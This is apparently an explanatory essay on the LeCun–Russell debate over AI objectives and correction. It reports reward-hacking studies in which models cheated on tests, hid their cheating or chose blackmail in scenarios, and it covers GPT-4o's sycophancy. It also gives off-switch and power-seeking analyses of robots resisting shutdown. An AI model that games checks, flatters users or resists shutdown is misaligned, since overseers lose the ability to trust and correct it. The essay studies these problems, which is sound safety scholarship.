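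The fossil-fuel example is a better test of LeCun's four points than Facebook is. People knew about the harm and could use laws and taxes to change the incentives, yet the correction came late. The obstacle was political, because oil companies have employees, shareholders and lobbyists to defend them. A machine that nobody profits from would have no such protection, but if a company profits from the machine, the company's defenders also protect the machine.

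LeCun wrote that society's attempts to fix the objectives of corporations and governments occasionally fail, and that this was a much more immediate existential threat than AI. His position was consistent only because he expected machines to be easier to correct than companies. Engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with a board of directors, so he may be right about a machine on its own. In practice, though, someone has to tell the engineers to make the change.

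### Bengio on risk and time

Bengio acted as mediator for much of the thread. In his summary, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid not to program proper "laws of robotics" into machines, while Russell worried that some gap would always remain between those laws and what people want. A powerful enough AI could exploit the gap, just as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. (Bengio made this gap the centre of his own argument in 2024.)

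His suggestion that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem makes part of the dispute about how much risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. If the 99.9% instead applies separately to each of a hundred independently built systems, the chance that at least one goes wrong is nearly 10%. LeCun denied that the risk was high.

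Bengio agreed with LeCun that we have much more control over machines than over people, because we can design and train machines' objectives. He hoped that machines that learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than machines that followed hard rules. But he found it hard to rule out completely that future systems might surpass humans in ways that foil our attempts to set their objectives.

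Bengio then accepted LeCun's four points but said he was concerned about the gradual increase in power of some agents, so far mostly large companies and governments. He argued that a bad objective or a bad law did limited, local harm while agents were weak, but that a smarter agent can exploit the flaw more easily and a more powerful one does more damage with it. He concluded that this leaves little warning or time to react.

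Suppose a society can absorb 1,000 units of damage before the harm becomes permanent, and people need 30 days to notice a bad objective and replace it. A system that does 10 units of damage a day leaves them 100 days, which is enough. A system that does 100 units a day leaves them only 10, so the same response comes too late. If the second system can also hide the damage for a while, people need more than 30 days.

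So updating objectives whenever bad effects emerge, as LeCun's third point requires, isn't enough for safety. People must also update them faster than the damage builds up. Facebook had years to change its objective.

### Defences if correction fails

LeCun argued that if correction failed, the machine would still be physically weak, and people could build a second machine to stop it. He expected the second machine to win because, he argued, specialised machines always beat general ones.

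A machine's physical vulnerability helps only if somebody decides to attack it. Anyone with access to Facebook's data centres could switch off the news feed, and Russell's claim that "we" cannot do so was about the company's interests, not the strength of its computers.

Specialised machines have an advantage in a contest with fixed rules and a known opponent, such as chess, but a protective machine would first have to work out which other machines had gone wrong. This is easy if a machine is attacking people, but much harder if it is doing its job in a way that slowly harms them. Bengio took Russell to be worried that armed defensive robots could have bad objectives too, which might leave people worse off. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. That limit would be another safeguard that designers had to get right.

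His last proposal was for AI to set the objectives of other AI. If people can build systems clever enough to foil their attempts at setting objectives, he wrote, they can also build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real, so the discriminator in effect sets the generator's objective.

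Bengio replied that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator ends up producing only the kind of image the discriminator rates highest. He made the same point about critics, networks that learn to predict how much reward an agent will get. In the standard actor-critic method, engineers use the critic's prediction as a baseline to make the agent's learning less erratic, not as the objective.

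Suppose the vacuum robot cleans 10 rooms on an average day, but its critic predicts 12. If training subtracts that prediction from each day's result as a baseline, the error lowers every score by the same 2 rooms, so an 11-room day still scores higher than a 9-room day. But if the robot's objective were to maximize the critic's prediction, the robot would look for situations that the critic overrates, even if it cleaned nothing there.

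A GAN's designers keep the discriminator useful by continuing to train it on real images. To do the same for a discriminator that judges behaviour, people would need a steady supply of reliable examples of good and bad conduct, including conduct nobody has seen before. Bengio said that there was much more research to do and that it wasn't too early to start.

### Correcting language models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, using a biased judge of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and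 urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The rollout began on a Thursday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. On Monday engineers began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

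LeCun could fairly cite this correction, which took less than a week. Russell could just as fairly reply that competent people had again chosen a bad objective, and that the system had learned to please people in ways that could harm them. The correction was quick because the fault was new and easy to see, OpenAI still had a better version to go back to, and the model did not resist.

If there is no good earlier version, engineers have to retrain the model. LeCun's remark about firmware doesn't fit this case well. Editing the objective of a machine that consults it whenever it plans changes the machine's behavior immediately, but a language model's training objective is used only during training. What the model learned is spread across billions of numbers inside the network, so there is no line of code to correct.

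Such a mistake can affect more than the task the model is being trained on. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored is called reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial regulations. In training runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behavior in these scenarios did not worsen.

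Jose and Stastny prevented most of the spread through inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated on the programming problems, but in the other scenarios it scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. They also tried first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking favorably. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, as intended. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

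A bad training objective can spoil a model's wider behaviour, but it doesn't always do so. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do it, but did not become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* also mentions another replication in which inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit.

Other researchers have tried to correct reward hacking itself. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a model trained on examples of reward hacking, which scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, against 20.9 for the original model. Removing 151 of the bad examples from the training data made almost no difference. Replacing them with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points, and the score fell in every training run. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), consistency training, which rewards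 a model for giving consistent answers, reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs. But several versions of it made an already sycophantic model more sycophantic, which a developer who checked only for reward hacking would have missed.

Engineers can also repair a model well enough to pass the usual tests without removing the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after learning to write insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers. When asked to format its answers like computer code, it gave harmful ones ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time, which is low enough for the repair to count as successful for most purposes.

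Mixing good and bad examples from the start worked less well. With insecure code making up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the questions also asked for code formatting. Inoculation prompting, which the researchers say Anthropic has used in training its own models, had a similar weakness. Training GPT-4.1 on its own responses helped, but in one experiment it still gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the inoculation sentence. These were small experiments on artificial data, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models.

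Commercial models may be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a correction can also make cheating harder to see. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where pressure on a model's written reasoning led it to cheat more but mention its cheating less.

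Under LeCun's third point, people update an objective when bad effects emerge, so they have to be able to see those effects. Dubiński and colleagues could find the remaining harmful answers because they knew what the bad training data looked like and wrote prompts that resembled it. A developer who doesn't know which examples caused the harmful answers has no obvious prompt to try.

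## Russell's proposal of machines unsure of their objective

Russell proposed machines that are unsure of their objective and have to learn it, whereas LeCun wanted people to add terms to a machine's objective as problems appeared. Russell set out his proposal in *Human Compatible* in October 2019, after a chapter answering people who thought the danger was imaginary or easy to avoid.

### Replies to the sceptics

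Russell answered LeCun's remark about destructive emotions with the coffee argument. He gave the same answer to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had accused AI pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Pinker had also argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with any serious risk, much as LeCun trusted competent engineers to do. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, Russell replied that this culture had also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He added that when a safety culture works, it is because people point out how things might fail.

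The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell answered that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but they wouldn't affect what it did unless its objective included them. He thought Brooks and Pinker were right, though, that such behaviour looks stupid to us. People notice when others are unhappy, usually care about it, and realize they don't know everything others want. Russell wanted to build something similar into machines.

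He was more sympathetic to an Oracle AI, a machine that only answers questions. Even an oracle might have an incentive to acquire more computers, or to influence its questioners so that they ask easier questions. Still, when his Berkeley centre asked workshop participants in 2018 what they would do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade, Russell said he would persuade developers to build an oracle first.

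### Three principles

The book's alternative rests on three principles, which Russell meant as a guide for researchers and not as laws for a robot to obey:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell used "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine learns these preferences but doesn't adopt them. If a robot watches him drink coffee every morning, it should learn that he wants coffee, without coming to want any itself.

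Russell's example of what can go wrong is a domestic robot looking after hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. The robot accounts for the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. A robot unsure of the family's preferences would have a reason to ask first.

Russell had worked since the late 1990s on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a reward. But the method assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, whereas a surgeon training a robot will stop to explain and point out mistakes. Russell therefore used assistance games, in which a human and a robot act together to satisfy the human's preferences, which only the human knows.

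In one of these games, Harriet makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and Robbie the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to Harriet and a staple 55 cents. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, to tell him that she values them about equally. He then makes 50 of each, worth $50, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50. Robbie can read the signal only because he knows how Harriet chooses her signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot learns from an action in an assistance game depends on the human's whole strategy.

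In the Facebook thread, Russell also concluded that machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value they don't know. This would help with variables a designer forgot to mention. If the vacuum robot were unsure whether people care about the time of day, it would have a reason to wait until breakfast. Bengio wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that he liked this use of uncertainty.

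### The off-switch game

The mathematics behind the proposal comes from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell a human about the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

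Suppose the robot is considering booking Harriet a hotel. It estimates a 0.6 chance that she would like it, which would make the booking worth +1 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it, which would make the booking worth −1. If the robot books at once, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and Harriet knows what she wants, she allows the booking when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

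The robot therefore gains 0.4 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it has no rule about off switches. In the version in Russell's book, the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. On average, booking at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 18.

The result holds whatever the robot believes, as long as Harriet decides correctly. If *U* is the plan's value to her, booking at once is worth the average of *U*, while waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

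A robot that is certain the plan is good expects a value of 1 whether it books or waits, so it gains nothing by deferring to Harriet. If there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake, it does better to disable the switch. The coffee robot is in this situation, and it treats a shutdown as an accident, like being struck by lightning, because it can't learn anything from one about whether fetching the coffee is a good idea.

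Harriet can also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. She allows a good booking with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*, or 0.6 − *e*. Booking at once is worth 0.2, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 0.1, and the robot would book the hotel without asking her.

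Later work confirmed that both the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence matter. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain.

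However, a designer can't make a robot safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because it learns too little from what people tell it. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough?

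The robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, which is supposed to shrink as it learns. In an October 2019 review, *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Alex Turner asked what would stop an AI from working out how the human behaves, updating its beliefs and then no longer allowing anyone to correct it.

In the hotel example, if the robot thinks the plan is good with probability *p* and that Harriet will misjudge it with probability *e*, booking at once is worth 2*p* − 1 and waiting is worth *p* − *e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only while it thinks Harriet is less likely to be wrong than it is.

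| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Books at once | Waits, and Harriet never errs | Waits, and Harriet errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If Harriet errs 10% of the time, the robot no longer has a reason to wait once it is 90% confident. Russell accepted that a robot might eventually stop deferring, and he distinguished a harmless case from a harmful one. In the harmless case, the robot's initial beliefs give some probability to Harriet's true preferences, so it becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain. She then has no reason to switch it off, because it does what she would have done.

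The harmful case arises when the robot's initial beliefs exclude the truth. Suppose it is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when the true value is 12 cents. Watching her for longer won't fix this, and the robot will end up certain that the value is 25 cents. It then has a fixed, wrong objective and no reason to let her correct it.

Russell's distinction answers Turner's objection only if somebody can tell whether the robot is right to be sure. The robot refuses to wait in either case. Harriet can tell that it was wrong when she dislikes the result, but by then it may have disabled the switch.

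The robot must also be right about how often Harriet errs. Suppose she errs 5% of the time and the robot assumes 50%. At its original confidence of 60%, it calculates that waiting is worth only 0.1, when the true value is 0.55, so it books at once for an expected 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another gap in their model, which assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn the same thing from Harriet's diary, it could disable the switch, read the diary and book the hotel only if she would like it. That is worth 0.6, more than the 0.55 from waiting for a Harriet who errs 5% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this assumption among the conditions that limit the result.

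### Mistakes in the robot's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used an example to show how a programming error can affect a machine in an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine scores the bad outcome as +54.

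The faulty machine is still uncertain what the human wants, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than that of the safe action, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to shut down when the human presses it.

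If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the button, the human can get an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine still has a reason to avoid any situation where the button works, and the danger returns if it succeeds. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on one small verified component, since programmers are more likely to get that right than an entire model of human preferences. He concluded that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

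*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. It treats shutdown as part of an assistance game but makes the shutdown command an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task.

Programmers could also misjudge how behaviour relates to preferences, even if their code has no errors. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual methods assume people act optimally or deviate from the optimum in some simple random way. Real people are much more complicated, so a machine may draw false conclusions about their preferences from accurate observations. Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before this happens.

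Russell proposed that a machine's initial beliefs should rule out no logically possible preference, so that they can't exclude the true one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) explains why this is difficult, using Russell's example of someone who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. A robot that never considered the day of the week can't learn this pattern. But a robot that considers every possible distinction may learn only what the person wants at eight minutes past midnight on 14 January, while standing in her bedroom.

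Russell suggested that a robot could start with a limited list and look for missing items whenever it could not explain a person's choices. He admitted he knew of no working examples.

### Attempts to build it

For years, researchers tested assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tested them in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>.

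An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because early in training, when it doesn't know the goal, it mostly puts blocks in the wrong place and loses reward. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the player's next actions, and used those predictions to plan. In simulation, the new assistant built about 27% of the house, and the player needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

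It also helped real people, who rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make a machine more helpful and easier to correct on an ordinary task. It is weak evidence about shutdown, because the game has no off switch and the assistant can't gain anything by deceiving or overpowering the player. The researchers also needed a realistic model of how people play. Simulated players that only maximised reward built houses much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of recorded human games. Making such a model may be much harder for somebody's whole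 life than for building a house.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden task for the model to work out, but left this for future work. Other researchers have studied when an assistant should ask a question, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), and how to infer goals from conversation, as in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025).

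*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward in every assistance game, unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problem that experts believe to be different, are the same. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game, such as one about building houses.

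### Is this objective design?

Designing an objective, in the narrow sense, means writing down a fixed cost or reward for the machine to optimise. Russell rejected this, writing that "putting in values" was exactly the mistake he wanted to avoid, because getting them right is difficult and getting them wrong might be catastrophic.

In a wider sense, designing an objective means choosing what the machine optimises, even if the machine has to find out some of the details. Russell's proposal is objective design in this sense, because his first principle is an objective. The Minecraft assistant also fits only the wider sense. Its designers wrote a reward formula that counts how many block changes bring the building closer to the blueprint, but left the assistant to infer the blueprint from the player.

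Laidlaw and colleagues still had to get the formula right. At one point, they tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They noted that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The assistant would have been just as uncertain about the blueprint as before.

A designer following Russell's principles would also have to choose the machine's initial beliefs, its model of human error and a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell provisionally suggested weighing everyone's preferences equally. Carey's sign error is a mistake in this part of the design and does the same kind of damage as a missing safeguard term.

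Much of the dispute with LeCun depends on how broadly people define objective design. In the thread, LeCun agreed that "designing good objectives is hard", and he wanted part of the objective to be trainable. Russell could accept much of LeCun's position if objective design is meant in the wide sense. He objected to the narrow version, in which people write the objective, add some simple terms and correct the result later.

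Whatever the definition, they still disagreed about how to get a machine to accept correction. Under LeCun's plan, people can change the objective, but between changes the machine optimises the current one. If that objective gives the hotel a value of +1, the machine gains nothing from Harriet's veto, so the designer needs a safeguard to make it defer to her. Russell's robot has 0.4 to gain from deferring, provided that its beliefs about her are roughly right. LeCun's designer has to foresee the ways a machine might avoid correction, while Russell's has to describe human preferences and mistakes well enough to give the machine an incentive to accept correction.

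## Theorems and tests on power-seeking after 2019

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought the Facebook thread had argued about the wrong question. Russell had shown what one robot would do with one objective, and Zador had answered that a real robot would have better options. Turner thought they should have specified a task and their beliefs about the machine's objective, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal. For trained systems, he thought the question was how likely a system was to learn to seek power. He conceded to LeCun and Zador that because people choose the objective, somebody has to explain why the one they choose would reward a machine for seeking power.

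Turner was already trying to prove theorems about power-seeking when the article appeared. He published early results that December in a post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and developed them with four co-authors in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which reached its final form in 2021. They mention the suspicion that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people, citing LeCun and Zador's article, and set out to show that the incentive to seek power can come from the layout of the environment instead.

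### A definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure how much power an agent has in some state, draw a reward function at random, work out the best the agent could do from there, and average the result over many draws. In symbols:

POWER<sub>D</sub>(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*D* is the probability distribution that the reward functions come from, and E is the average over it. *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if its reward function is *R*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

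Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and with three states to choose from it has 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more power than the alternative does. An agent can therefore seek power harmlessly, for example by staying out of a room it couldn't leave.

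### The theorem about shutdown

The result relevant to off switches assumes that the world is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, and that the agent always knows exactly which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Rewards received before the agent settles into its long-run behavior therefore don't matter.

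Now take any reward function and shuffle it, keeping the same numbers but attaching them to different states. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such shuffles an orbit. They prove that if an agent can reach a state *x* and stay there, and could also stay in some other state, then

P<sub>D</sub>(not *x*) ≥<sub>most</sub> P<sub>D</sub>(*x*)

for every distribution *D*. The left side is the probability that some optimal policy ends up anywhere other than *x*, and the right side is the probability that one ends up in *x*. The sign ≥<sub>most</sub> means that at least as many shuffles of *D* make the left side larger as make the right side larger. If the agent has at least three such states to choose from, the reverse statement is false.

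Models of a task often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. To end up anywhere else, the agent must avoid that state altogether, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for most shuffles of the rewards. The same result shows that in the video game Pac-Man, not dying at once is optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

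Suppose people can switch a robot off, which leaves it in one state forever. If it stays on, it can settle in the kitchen, the office or the garden. The rewards for the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the robot goes wherever the reward is highest. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is optimal for a quarter of reward functions and staying on for three quarters. If the robot had 99 places to settle instead of three, staying on would be optimal for 99% of reward functions.

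Counting the possible cases gives the same fraction without any random draws. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned in 24 ways. Being off gets the 4 in six of these, and the robot does better by staying on in the other 18. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that the fraction is at least three quarters for a small example with four such states, where the original theorem guaranteed only half. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

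The share of reward functions that favour staying on depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose the robot must first pass through a corridor that has its own random reward. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the corridor with being off, and each is better under half of the reward functions. As the robot gives more weight to later rewards, the share that favours staying on rises from a half to three quarters. The vacuum robot with an hour left in its day was at the short-sighted end of this range.

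Power-seeking does not follow from the definition of an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to more power than another (0.75 against 0.67) but is the best route for only a third of reward functions.

### Random objectives and designed ones

Designers don't assign a robot's rewards at random. A designer who wants the robot to accept being switched off can choose one of the six assignments that put "off" first, and the other 18 then have no bearing on what the robot does. LeCun's argument was always about how likely a competent engineer is to pick an objective that favours staying on, whereas the theorem gives only the share of possible objectives that do.

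Each of those six assignments produces a robot that switches itself off at once and never visits the kitchen. A useful robot has to prefer the kitchen until somebody wants it off. The designer could split the off state in two, "off because a person asked" and "off for no reason", and reward only the first. But if the reward is too high, the robot has an incentive to annoy people until they switch it off, and if it is too low, the robot goes back to avoiding the switch. The theorem does not cover how hard this balance is to get right.

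Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions. But they say we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, and LeCun could accept this. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward without the bad incentives, which Russell could accept.

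Turner thought the counting was still a reason for caution. He argued that if you had good evidence that typing random strings usually made your computer explode, you would find out what causes the explosions before typing your thesis, even though a thesis isn't random. The comparison is fair up to a point, but in the robot's case the cause is known. The robot avoids the switch whenever something it can do while on is worth more than being off. It is still uncertain how often designers would fail to notice this.

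The theorem could help to estimate the damage when an objective is wrong. If 1% of robots got an objective no better than a random one, about 0.75% of all the robots in the example would avoid shutdown. But most real mistakes leave an objective fairly close to what its designer meant, and the theorem doesn't cover how robots with such objectives behave.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raised five objections to theorems of this kind, one of which was that they neglect designers. He argued that we want to know what will happen given the choices people will make, and that a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that people should use some judgement. The claim that choosing a good reward is difficult would need a separate argument.

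Thorstad also distinguished three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that an agent may actually pursue power, and that it may pursue so much power that it permanently disempowers humanity. He pointed out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown and only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

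This is a good objection to using the theorem as proof of an existential risk, and Turner and colleagues write that they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. The objection is weaker against Russell's side of the 2019 argument, because LeCun was relying on people to correct bad objectives. A machine that avoids being switched off is already a problem for that plan, even if it never tries to take over the world.

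Two years later, Thorstad (2026) raised what may be his best objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values helping at 1 and the three crimes at −100, −150 and −500. If you shuffle those values among the four options, a crime gets the highest value in 18 cases out of 24, the same three quarters as for the robot. But it would be absurd to conclude that he narrowly escaped being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him any more dangerous.

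The question is then whether training makes an AI more like Thorstad or more like a random draw. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. Russell would reply, as he did to Brooks, that a machine can understand an objection without being motivated by it. Thorstad had anticipated this reply in 2024. He accepted that someone could argue that machines will lack the motivation, but said that the theorems simply assume they will.

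Both papers also use a thought experiment to challenge the counting itself. In it, the robot's off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world still has three rooms, 97% of random reward functions make it optimal to enter Dreamland. Thorstad says that this leaves Turner with two unattractive answers. One is that Dreamland would really work, which would give designers an easy way to make machines shut themselves away. The other is that a clever robot would see that all the dreams are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

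The second answer seems right, and it weakens Russell's argument less than Turner's. An objective about coffee gives every dream a value of zero, because no coffee gets delivered in Dreamland. The coffee robot avoids its off switch because of what its objective is about, and we can see that without counting states. The figure of three quarters is less secure, because it depends on how the modeller divides up the world. With one state for being off and 99 rooms, it would be 99%, even though the robot and the switch are the same.

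### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the argument on its own terms. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, might have desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she is likely to do. If Sia has only two options, she is just as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are.

This differs from the result about the robot because Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up. She might want to calculate the digits of pi and have to choose between carrying on and pausing to turn humanity into computer parts. Counting only the digits she ends up with means assuming that she doesn't mind the interruption.

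Gallow does find some patterns when there are more than two options or a series of choices. Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait to see the next one. Only one of her possible plans takes the first prize, so she will very probably wait. Turner's result about the robot and its rooms relies on the same reasoning.

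But Gallow denies that a preference for more choices amounts to a survival instinct. In another of his games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With ten rounds she has eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option straight away. All else being equal, if her desires are random, she is much more likely to pull the trigger. It is odd for the safe option to end the game, since staying safe normally leaves you with more choices, but the example shows that whether random desires favor survival depends on the details of the decision.

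Gallow's finding about desires gives Russell more support. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a single fixed one. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three. He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

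Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default. He notes that an agent can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it. People who pick a number between one and a billion prefer round numbers, but very few pick 500,000,000.

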